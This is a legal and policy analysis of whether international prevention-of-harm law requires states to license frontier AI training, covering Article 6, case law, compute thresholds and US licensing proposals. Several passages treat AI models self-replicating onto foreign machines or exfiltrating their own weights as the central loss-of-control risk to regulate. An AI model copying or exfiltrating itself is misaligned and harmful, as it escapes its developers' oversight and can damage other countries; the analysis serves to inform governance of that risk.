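The wording also became milder. The draft article in the International Law Commission's *International Liability for Injurious Consequences of Acts Not Prohibited by International Law* (1994) obliged states to "ensure" that nobody carried out a risky activity without authorization, whereas the 2001 text obliges them to "require" authorization. An unlicensed training run would look like a breach by the state under the earlier wording, but under the later one the state could answer that it had a licensing law, which the company broke. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Seabed Disputes Chamber held in 2011 that a duty "to ensure" calls for best efforts, not success in every case.

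In its 1994 commentary, the Commission also thought that requiring authorization created a presumption that the state knew about the risky activities on its territory. This presumption would have helped a state complaining about AI, but it does not appear in the 2001 commentary on Article 6, where the Commission says instead that a state must ascertain whether such activities are taking place.

*Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes the resistance to a similar presumption that Barboza had proposed. Developing countries objected that multinational companies often controlled the plants and understood their risks, as Union Carbide did at Bhopal in India. This objection is weaker for the wealthy states where most frontier developers work. Still, without the presumption, a complaining state would have to show what the home government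 knew or should have found out about a run.

### The limit to physical consequences

Article 1 limits the 2001 articles to activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this limit to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. Its commentary does not discuss software, but under it the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality by the operation of a natural law, not from "an intervening policy decision".

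The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not by itself lead to their use in war, because a government has to decide to use them. But the explosives might go off by accident, and the Commission accepts that this danger is inherent in the stockpile.

The example helps separate AI misuse from loss of control. If a thief steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the harm depends on a person's decision, as it does when someone uses stored weapons. A model that copies itself onto foreign machines without anyone directing it is more like an explosion at the depot. Self-replication is therefore the frontier AI risk to which Article 6 is most likely to apply.

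Even so, an opponent can argue that the harm comes from the information in the weights, not from any physical property of training. A supporter can answer that a disabled water plant is a physical consequence and that the Commission meant to exclude economic policy. The opponent's argument is closer to the Commission's words, but the supporter has a fair point about its purpose.

Pemmaraju, who was special rapporteur when the Commission completed the articles, writes that prior authorization and the related duties "could progressively be extended" to newer concerns such as cyberattacks. This reads as a proposal to develop the law, not a description of the law in 2023. A lawyer applying Article 6 to AI would probably have to argue by analogy. The broader prevention duty might still apply, but it does not contain the words "prior authorization".

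### A text that governments have not made binding

The Commission recommended that states turn the articles into a convention, but they have not done so. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) commended the articles to governments "once again", without prejudice to any future action, and put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's eighty-second session, in 2027.

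Governments disagree about the legal status of the articles. The United Nations' *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* summarizes a 2019 debate in which some delegations wanted to leave the articles in their existing form. These delegations described them variously as non-binding guidance and as customary law. Other delegations thought a single convention could be useful.

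The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* reports a similar split in 2022. Egypt wanted a binding convention, and Türkiye preferred guidance that left states some flexibility. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from a convention but called the articles authoritative guidance and urged states to follow them.

The US position matters particularly because so many frontier developers are based there. In the same debate, Bigge (2022), in *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, told delegations that states should regard the articles as "non-binding standards". This statement probably would not make the United States a persistent objector to a customary rule on authorization, because it concerned the status of the whole text and did not deny any particular duty. But the statement does make it harder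 to show that the United States accepts Article 6 as law.

A non-binding text can still restate a customary rule. Pemmaraju writes that courts have confirmed the components of the articles, including prior authorization, and that lawyers now consider them part of customary law. He knows the articles well, though he is also describing the success of his own project. The judgments he discusses support due diligence, impact assessment and co-operation, but he cites none in which a court held a state responsible for failing to require authorization.

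An official survey of the case law points the same way, at least for the articles' first twelve years. The United Nations' *Compilation of decisions of international courts, tribunals and other bodies* (2013) identifies only five decisions in which a party or a judge invoked the articles or their drafts:

- In 1995, Judge Palmer used the draft provisions on risk and assessment in a dissent about French nuclear tests.
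- In 2001, Judge Anderson cited Articles 1 and 3 in a separate opinion about a British nuclear fuel plant.
- In 2003, the arbitrator Michael Reisman cited Article 5 in a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over access to information.
- In Pulp Mills, Uruguay relied on Article 9 to show that Argentina had no veto.
- In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber quoted the commentary on Article 3 to explain due diligence.

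None of the extracts in the 2013 compilation rests on Article 6, which shows that courts and litigants had found other parts of the text more useful. The UN has issued three more compilations since, so the 2013 one cannot prove that no court has ever treated the article as customary international law.

The Commission cites little authority for Article 6. It called prior authorization a "fundamental principle", but in its commentary it cites only two cases, Corfu Channel and the Trail Smelter arbitration over fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States. Neither tribunal held that a state must license dangerous activities. The Commission says only that Article 6 is "compatible with" the Trail Smelter ruling.

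The members who called the rule unnecessary in 1993 also, perhaps unintentionally, gave a reason to doubt that it is customary law, which requires both state practice and evidence that states act from a sense of legal obligation. If states license dangerous plants to protect themselves, there may be plenty of practice but little such evidence.

### How impact assessment became a legal duty

The evidence for a duty to carry out environmental impact assessments is stronger. According to the International Law Commission, the United States introduced the requirement in national law in the 1970s, and Canada and Europe followed. A European directive set minimum standards in 1985, and by the 1990s about 70 developing countries had legislation of some kind. The Commission could also cite many treaties. The International Court of Justice relied on such acceptance when it recognised the duty in Pulp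 Mills.

The Court applied the duty again in 2015, in the two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. As Pemmaraju recounts, it found that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. The Court held that Nicaragua did not have to assess the effects of its own dredging of the river, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm across the border.

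The ruling on the road is relevant to the hypothetical company, whose run has not begun, because it shows that a state can breach at least one part of the prevention duty without any proof of harm, if it skips a step that the law requires in advance. But the case does not support a duty to license. Both governments were carrying out the works themselves, so the Court had no reason to ask whether either should have required a private company to get permission.

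The two requirements differ in ways that matter for an AI statute.

| | Impact assessment | Prior authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen before the activity starts | Someone studies the possible harm to other countries | A public authority gives permission |
| Who usually does the work | The operator, under guidelines from the state | A public authority |
| What the International Court of Justice held in 2010 and 2015 | General international law requires it where there is a risk of significant harm across a border | No ruling that general international law requires it |
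| What each state may decide | The content of the assessment | The form of the authorization |
| If the risk looks serious | The activity does not stop automatically | The authority can refuse permission or attach conditions |

An advocate of licensing could argue that a duty to assess implies a duty to authorize, since an assessment is of little use if nobody has to decide anything after reading it. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration supports this argument because it calls for assessments of activities that are "subject to a decision of a competent national authority", which implies that an authority will make a decision.

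In Pulp Mills, however, the Court said that each state should determine the content of the assessment in its legislation "or in the authorization process for the project". The word "or" suggests that a state could require assessments by statute without a permit system, although the Court was discussing the content of assessments and was not considering a system without permits. A legislature could therefore require a developer to assess a run and submit the results, give officials the power to intervene, and let the run start unless they did. Such a law would probably satisfy the duty to assess but would not comply with Article 6.

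### Treaties that require a licence

Some treaties require states to authorize particular activities. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space by the appropriate state. Article 7 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have a licensing system for civil nuclear power plants and to prohibit their operation without a licence. Pemmaraju explains that companies operating on the deep seabed need both a sponsoring state and a licence from the International Seabed Authority.

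One reading of these treaties is that states license reactors and private space activities because diligence requires licensing for very dangerous activities. The International Law Commission gives the nuclear industry and outer space as examples of fields with "ultra-hazardous" activities, in which the danger rarely materialises but can be grave when it does. It says that such activities require a much higher standard of care in both making and enforcing policy. On this reading, states should also license frontier training if it is dangerous in the same way.

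The argument then depends on whether frontier training is ultra-hazardous. It fits the definition if it carries a small but real and foreseeable chance of a catastrophic loss of control. But scientists still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, whereas engineers had decades of experience with reactor accidents and rocket failures when they wrote safety rules for those fields. A court would probably want firmer evidence before treating a training run like a reactor.

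The treaties can also be read as evidence that states must license an activity only if they have expressly agreed to do so. If general international law already required a licence for every dangerous activity, the clauses would have added little. The history gives this reading some support. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states quickly agreed on conventions about early notification and emergency assistance, but did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. In the 2019 UN debate, some delegations said they preferred agreements for particular sectors to a general convention on hazardous activities.

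This reading has limits, because states often put an existing duty into a treaty to make it more precise. Many treaties required impact assessments before 2010, and nobody concluded that the duty existed only in those treaties. The Court treated widespread acceptance of such assessments as a reason to recognise a general rule. Licensing clauses could in time support a general rule too, but examples from space, nuclear power and the seabed are a narrow basis for a rule about all hazardous activities.

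The space treaty is also a weaker precedent for AI than the nuclear convention. Article VI of the space treaty makes a state internationally responsible for the space activities of its private companies, so a government has an obvious reason to control who may carry them out. No comparable rule makes a state answerable for everything an AI company does. The nuclear convention concerns a few large installations that officials can find and inspect, and an accident at one of them can harm people in many countries.

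The treaties do not prove that states must license frontier runs, but they show what governments have considered appropriate when a few operators could cause large-scale harm. A government that licenses its reactors and rocket launches would therefore need a good explanation for having no prior check on frontier training.

### The case for a licence, step by step

Without a binding text on AI, advocates of licensing have to derive the requirement from the prevention duty. Their best argument starts from what a state needs to know.

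1. A state must take steps to identify activities under its control that risk serious harm abroad.
2. A frontier model can cause such harm before its release, for example if someone steals the weights or the model copies itself during testing.
3. The state therefore has to learn about the run, and obtain an assessment of its risks, before that danger arises.
4. Knowledge alone does not prevent harm, so the state also needs the power to stop the run or change it.
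5. A state that must know about each run, assess it and be able to refuse it has to operate a licensing system.

The first step is well supported. The International Law Commission says in its commentary on Article 3 that a state's duty includes identifying risky activities and continues over time. The Court's 2025 statement that states must actively seek information also supports this step. The second step depends on facts about AI, but theft and copying during a test are both plausible.

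A state that learned of a serious danger but had no legal power to act on it would also struggle to show that it had exercised administrative control. The Commission recalls that after a fire at a Sandoz warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. Switzerland thus accepted that weak regulation of private companies can be a government's own failure, but it did not say that it should have required a licence.

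The argument is weakest at the fifth step. A state could require companies to report each training run 90 days in advance, submit an assessment, and obey any order to stop. The state would know about the run, assess it and be able to block it, but the run could start if officials did nothing.

Advocates can repair this step by adding the premise that official inaction should not be enough to let an activity begin when the possible harm is disastrous and irreversible. This is a reasonable policy principle, and Article 6 reflects it. The two sides' main disagreement is over whether the prevention duty already contains it. The Court has said that graver risks call for more care, but not that they require a particular default when officials do not act.

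### The state's freedom to choose its means

The opposing argument starts from the nature of due diligence.

1. Due diligence requires a proper effort to prevent harm, and a state may choose how to make it unless a legal rule prescribes the means.
2. For projects that may cause serious harm across a border, the Court has prescribed an assessment in advance, and it lets each state decide what the assessment contains.
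3. No treaty prescribes a licence for AI training, and Article 6 is neither binding in itself nor clearly applicable to software.
4. A state that can prevent the harm as effectively by other means has therefore done what the duty requires.

Opponents of licensing sometimes also cite the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 5 of its 2001 articles, where the Commission says that it is "left entirely up to" states to decide on the necessary measures. The quotation is accurate but misleading on its own, because Article 6 requires states to make prior authorization one of those measures. A government cannot easily rely on Article 5 for its freedom and then dismiss Article 6 as non-binding. It does better to rely on the Court, which has left states considerable latitude without adopting Article 6.

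A state's freedom to choose its rules also has limits. In the Alabama arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns, but the tribunal thought this too narrow. A government that hosts AI developers therefore cannot defend a weak law merely by showing that it regulates other software companies in the same way.

The fourth step contains a factual claim that the government would have to support. The government may say that reporting and emergency powers work as well as a licence, but another state can ask how many inspectors it has, how quickly they can act, and whether they have ever stopped a run. If the answers are poor, the government cannot rely on freedom of means, because the means it chose do not work. The opposing argument is therefore much stronger for a competent government that has chosen a lighter system than for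 one that has no system.

### A check before the risk arises

Both arguments leave room for a middle position. Under this position, before a frontier run creates a serious risk to other countries, the home state must have a procedure that notifies a public authority of the run, gives that authority an assessment of the risk abroad, and allows it to stop or change the run in time. The state may decide whether the procedure is a licence.

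Each part of this position has a basis in existing law. The duty to seek information supports requiring that the authority know about the run, the Court's rulings support the assessment, and the Pulp Mills formula supports the power to intervene through administrative control. Combining the parts and applying them to AI is an inference, and a state that denied any prevention duty for digital harm would reject it. For severe physical harm, though, the position describes the law better than either a fixed duty to license or complete freedom to wait.

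The position also sets a deadline for the check, and the deadline depends on the danger. A check before the first tests with outside access might be early enough to stop a finished model from copying itself, but guarding against theft probably requires one before training or soon after it starts.

On this view, if the risk is foreseeable and serious, another state could argue that the hypothetical company's home state is already failing in its duty because it requires no prior check of any kind. The home state's laws on fraud and product safety do not require anyone to notify officials before the run or to assess what the model might do abroad. The home state could cure this failure without passing a licensing law.

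Several developments could turn this flexible duty into a duty to license. The clearest is a treaty, which could copy the licensing clause in the Convention on Nuclear Safety almost word for word. Customary law could also change if the states that host frontier developers began to license training and said that international law required it. Only a few states host these developers, so their practice would carry unusual weight, and firm opposition from one or two of them could prevent a rule from forming. A court could also recognise Article 6 as custom and read "physical consequences" broadly enough to include damage through software.

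Licensing could become necessary for a particular state without any change in the general law. Suppose a government relies on advance reports, but companies repeatedly file them late or officials need four months to assess a run that lasts three. Once the government knows that this system cannot stop a dangerous run in time, keeping it unchanged is no longer a reasonable effort. The government could hire more staff or lengthen the notice period. If those changes failed, requiring permission before any run starts might be the only appropriate measure left.

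Better evidence about the danger would have a similar effect, because the standard of care rises with knowledge. If tests showed that models above a certain level could regularly escape from well-secured data centres, there would be a much stronger case for calling their training ultra-hazardous and for not letting a run begin by default before an official has reviewed its file.

The difference between a licence and a lighter check also shrinks once officials know about a serious risk from a specific run. Suppose a developer reports that its next model will probably be able to replicate itself and that its security is inadequate. If the government has the power to stop the run but reads the report and does nothing, it has in practice allowed the run. It could not defend itself by pointing out that its law did not require a permit.

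## Choosing what needs a licence, and at what stage

A legislature that wants to license frontier AI has to decide who needs permission, when they need it, and which projects are large or dangerous enough to require it. A government that instead requires companies to report runs in advance, and keeps the power to stop them, faces much the same choices, because it must define which runs to report. A poorly drafted law can fail to cover the most dangerous model.

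### Two early designs

Current designs owe much to two papers. One, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, outlines two licences. A company would need a deployment licence to offer a new frontier model widely, and would have to keep meeting safety standards to retain the licence. At an earlier stage, it would need a development licence, which would mainly cover security and risk management.

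They also wanted a risk assessment to determine the terms of release. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the company might have to monitor the model closely for, say, 12 months. A company could release a model with both dangerous and safe uses under safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. A company that found severe risks it could not reduce would have to withhold the model, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

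The white paper left most of the procedure open, and its authors admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. *Certified Safe* (2024) filled in much of the procedure, borrowing mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. In its proposal, an imaginary Federal AI Administration runs an approval process with five phases, and a company cannot enter the next phase until the agency agrees.

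1. The company reports how much computation it plans to use. Projects below 10²⁶ FLOP normally leave the process here.
2. The company applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the data and the schedule, forecasts what the model will be able to do at several points in the run, and sets out its safety measures and the security of its data centres. A board of officials and outside experts checks the application.
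3. During training, the company tests saved copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, against its forecasts. Meanwhile the two sides settle the requirements for release and the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
4. After training, the company carries out those tests and the agency decides whether to allow release.
5. After release, the company maintains the agreed safeguards, and the agency can order a recall.

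The forecasts are useful because they give the agency something to judge before a model exists. If a checkpoint's results fall outside the forecast range, the company must revise its forecasts, and the agency can demand stronger security or pause the run. Companies have a reason to forecast accurately, since one that forecasts too high pays for protection it did not need and one that forecasts too low risks a pause. But *Certified Safe* concedes that the available methods may not predict the sudden appearance of a new ability, which is a serious gap if that ability is replication.

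The scheme could also be introduced in stages. A first law might require approval only before release, with the Training Authorization added once models become more attractive to thieves.

### The developer, the run, the model or the data centre

Under a developer licence, as in banking, the authority approves the company and then supervises what it does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the company because individual models are becoming a poor target for regulation. If developers learn to update a model's weights continuously, there may be no finished model to approve. A developer licence can also cover small experiments, staff vetting and internal use, which rules about single models tend to leave out. The drawback is that a company with a good record could start an unusually dangerous run under a licence granted without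 any review of that run.

Licensing the run fits the law of prevention better, since Article 6 is about risky activities and major changes to them. The caseload should also be manageable, because Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. However, companies can split a run into steps that may each look too small to need permission, for example by training a base model, improving it six months later and improving it again after that. A statute's threshold would have to apply to the total training behind one set of weights.

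*Certified Safe* applies approval to the model, presumably because the model is what causes the damage and what an examiner can test. But the model may change after the authority approves it, and the same weights can become far more capable when someone connects them to new tools.

Data centres are large and few, and officials can visit them. Under *Certified Safe*, a site could earn certification for a given level of security, and companies could train their most capable models only at sites that can resist well-resourced attackers. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymized reports on how the largest centres use their chips, which could reveal an unreported run. But regulators would learn very little from a site licence alone about what happens inside, because one site can host many runs. Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs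 the size of GPT-4 every month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

A sensible statute would probably license the developer for what stays the same between projects, such as security and internal controls, and require a shorter approval process for each large training run. Site certification could be a condition of that approval. This would cost more to administer than a single licence, but the regulator would not have to re-examine the whole company every time it trains a model.

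### Before training, before internal use or before release

A training licence lets the authority insist on security in time. It also comes before the company has spent heavily on the run, so a refusal costs everyone less. But an authority that has only plans and forecasts to judge may approve everything, or may delay harmless projects because it cannot rule out harm.

States can introduce a licensing requirement in stages. Belfield describes a path that starts with advance notice of frontier runs. The next step is a compulsory risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The last step is approval, similar to the permission regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If regulators also had the power to stop runs, the risk assessment step would already provide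 the prior check that the prevention duty probably requires.

Requiring a licence before internal use gives the authority a model to test, but it is hard to define when internal use begins. Engineers try out checkpoints throughout training, and testing a model for dangerous skills may involve giving it tools. *Certified Safe* lists covert internal deployment among the main ways a company could evade its scheme. A drafter could tie the licence requirement to an event that leaves a record, such as first giving a model access to the internet, the company's production code or credentials for other computers.

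A release licence is the easiest to enforce and rests on the best evidence, but it may come too late to prevent the model from being stolen or copying itself. Models still need review after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light reassessment, for instance every three months, because users and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from them.

For replication, the most important licensing decision comes before internal use, when the authority can test the model and it has had little opportunity to spread. The check before training can be narrower and deal mainly with security. Release needs a further decision, because publishing the weights would let anyone remove the safeguards.

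### Revenue, spending, capability or compute

Any licensing system also needs a trigger, the measurement that determines whether a project needs a licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

A licence requirement based on revenue would be easy to check from a company's accounts and would spare small firms. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, and a company can finish a dangerous model long before earning money from it. Revenue is more useful for deciding how much paperwork a developer can bear.

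A licensing threshold based on training spending is more closely tied to the activity being licensed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and also exceeded a compute threshold. However, chips improve every year, so the same budget buys a more capable model later. A company that owns its data centres also has some freedom in how it calculates the cost of a training run.

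Capability is by far the best match for the danger, but it can't be tested until there is a model, and a company that has never looked for a skill may not know that its model has it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider regulating the risk itself. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The researchers would like AI regulators to define similar limits, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to settle individual cases.

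The remaining option is training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends most fully. A company can estimate how much compute it will use before training and calculate the amount easily afterwards, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design. More compute generally means more capability, so a company that cuts its compute to avoid the law usually ends up with a weaker model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so the burden falls on firms that can afford it. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶.

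A newer candidate for a licensing trigger is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on it. He acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect advances made after pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would do some good but that companies could game them. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would score badly on ordinary text. Compute remains a more practical licensing trigger.

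### Working out the compute

A common approximation is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

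Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A larger model, with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, gives:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first model would need a licence under a threshold of 10²⁵ but not 10²⁶, and the second would need one under either. The table compares them with some real models, using figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) and, for Grok 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI.

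| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| First example | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Second example | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Small design choices can move a model across a threshold. If the developer in the second example used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, training would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the higher threshold, and the model would probably be almost as good. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token. If the second example used 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, training would take only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The statute should therefore count the operations the chips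 perform, not the model's total parameters. *Certified Safe* would also let the agency cover projects slightly below the threshold, or smaller ones with unusual designs.

The choice of compute threshold determines the agency's workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81. They estimated that the load would be much steadier, at about 14 to 16 new models a year, if the threshold moved with the frontier to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

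A moving threshold has a serious flaw for safety purposes because it would keep rising with frontier training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year on Epoch AI's figures, even as dangerous capabilities required less compute. Measured against Grok 4, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It suits an agency that wants to manage its caseload better than one that wants to catch every model able to replicate itself.

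### What the count misses

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the requirement shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. For an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. *Certified Safe* gives an early example, in which the best model of 2021, with 280 billion parameters, did worse on a standard knowledge test than a model from late 2023 with only 7 billion. Regulators therefore have to lower a compute threshold over time if it is to keep covering the same abilities, and dangerous training may eventually fit on clusters too small for any authority to watch.

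Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, is a quicker way to the same result. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a company reuses an existing model in this way. With that allowance, the first example above would count as 1.8 × 10²⁶ if its developer had distilled it, and would cross both thresholds. Distillation matters particularly for replication, because a smaller model is easier to move and can run on more computers.

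The compute count may also leave out reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to exclude it because it usually added only about 1 percent to the compute of pre-training. But they also reported that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which weakens the case for their advice. The case is weaker still now that there are reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to large-scale reinforcement learning. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that thresholds drawn up before these models would not have captured them, although they were clearly at the frontier.

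The EU AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the phrase covers the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless it is stretched. The recital supports the broader reading, but a new statute should explicitly count every stage of training. Even a full count has limits, because a few weeks of practice at breaking into computers might add little to the total but greatly increase a model's ability to spread.

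A developer can make a finished model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to run a model can usually make up for about 100 times less training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that memory and software tools can turn a modest model into a powerful agent, and that existing thresholds attach no duties to any of these methods. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would include the computation used to run a model in any measure of its ability. Including it makes sense after training, but before training nobody can know how customers or thieves will run the model.

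### Whether the trigger catches models that can replicate

To replicate itself, a model mostly needs the skills of a good software engineer and a competent hacker. It is likely to get these from practice on long computing tasks and from the tools around it, so the size of its pre-training run is only a rough indication of whether it can replicate.

Compute triggers are still useful here because new abilities have tended to appear first in the largest models, so a trigger near the frontier would give the authority an early look at them. Smaller models might reach the same level a year or two later, but by then the authority would at least know what to look for. This only works if the threshold is low enough to include the frontier, and it is now doubtful that 10²⁶ is low enough.

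GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was already below a 10²⁶ threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from December 5, 2026, quoted the developer Anthropic as saying that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, including post-training. A reply noted that this described most of Anthropic's models from that year, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a 10²⁶ threshold seems to exclude several models that advanced the frontier.

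EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a higher figure from Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, who put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs. Both accounts could be true if companies differ in how efficiently they train or if the accounts describe different models. That would be a problem for a compute trigger, because models of similar ability could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

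Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵, saying it would impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. His objection is much stronger if developers who cross the threshold must apply for a full licence than if they need only send the authority a short file and wait a few weeks. How low the threshold can safely go therefore depends on how much the law requires of companies that cross it.

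### Compute to start the review, capability to decide it

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter and basing a company's obligations on closer examination. Koessler and colleagues similarly would use compute to identify models that deserve attention, capability tests to determine whether those models need further safeguards, and judgments about acceptable risk to help decide where to set the capability limits. Ansari, who is more critical of compute thresholds, also accepts them as a first screen.

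The two measures are split because they fail in different ways. Compute is known early and is hard to dispute, but it is a weak indicator of what a particular model can do, so relying on it alone would lead the authority to restrict harmless models and overlook dangerous ones. A capability test is a much better indicator, but it comes late, and a careless or dishonest developer can get the wrong result from it. If the law relied on capability alone, the authority might not learn of a model until after it had been stolen.

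A statute might require a company planning to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, counting all the training behind the same weights, to file its security plan and forecasts and wait for the authority to accept them before starting. The company would then stop at a hold point after pre-training, and again before internal use, so that examiners could test for replication capability. Both worked examples would go through this review. The larger model could proceed quickly if it failed to replicate even with good tools and plenty of time. If the smaller one succeeded, it would face strict conditions, even though it had used less than a sixth as much compute.

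At the first step, before there is a model to test, the best evidence is the developer's previous model. If that model can already set up copies of itself on other machines, the authority should assume that a stronger successor will be able to as well, and require the corresponding security from the start. If the previous model is far from being able to do this, a lighter check is probably enough until the first checkpoint results arrive.

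The law also needs a way to reach models below the compute threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model by its capabilities as well as by its compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for a biology model trained with only about 10²⁴ FLOP. A similar power for replication would let an authority designate a distilled model or a new agent. It would work better if developers also had to report any model that passed a replication test, whatever its size, because an authority cannot designate a model it does not know about.

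The threshold should be easy to change. Heim and Koessler note that it might need to rise if models above it prove harmless, and to fall as training becomes more efficient. The risk of models replicating themselves is mostly a reason to lower it. If a government learned that smaller models could copy themselves onto foreign computers but kept its threshold at 10²⁶, it would find it hard to defend its rules as "appropriate", however carefully it reviewed the few runs above the threshold.

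## Licensing bills and frameworks in the US Congress

Many federal proposals for regulating frontier AI set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, which probably leaves out several leading models. They differ more over whether a company whose model crosses the threshold must wait for permission or may go ahead unless officials stop it.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. A pending bill has no legal force, so the US government cannot cite one as part of its "appropriate rules". Another state might cite the bill against the US, as evidence that American legislators knew about the danger and were considering a remedy.

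### Licensing plans from 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the United States needed a licensing regime for AI. He wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require security guarantees before deployment.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing that May. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms, Altman suggested a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Companies would have to meet safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities such as the ability to "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning that a model copies its own weights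 out of the developer's systems. He also wanted independent audits.

Altman's written testimony mentioned licensing or registration for both the development and the release of powerful models. This outline comes close to a training licence aimed at replication, but Altman did not explain how an agency could judge a model's capabilities before training. He was also referring to future systems, not the models of 2023.

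Others at the hearing disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, feared that companies would capture a new agency and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

Four months later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal nevertheless published a framework for licensing by an independent oversight body. The framework covered companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have had to register information about its models, manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The oversight body could have audited applicants, and both the body and injured people could have sued companies.

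The framework did not make clear whether a company needed a licence before it began training. It applied to companies "developing" models, which could include training, but the only condition tied to a particular stage was testing before deployment.

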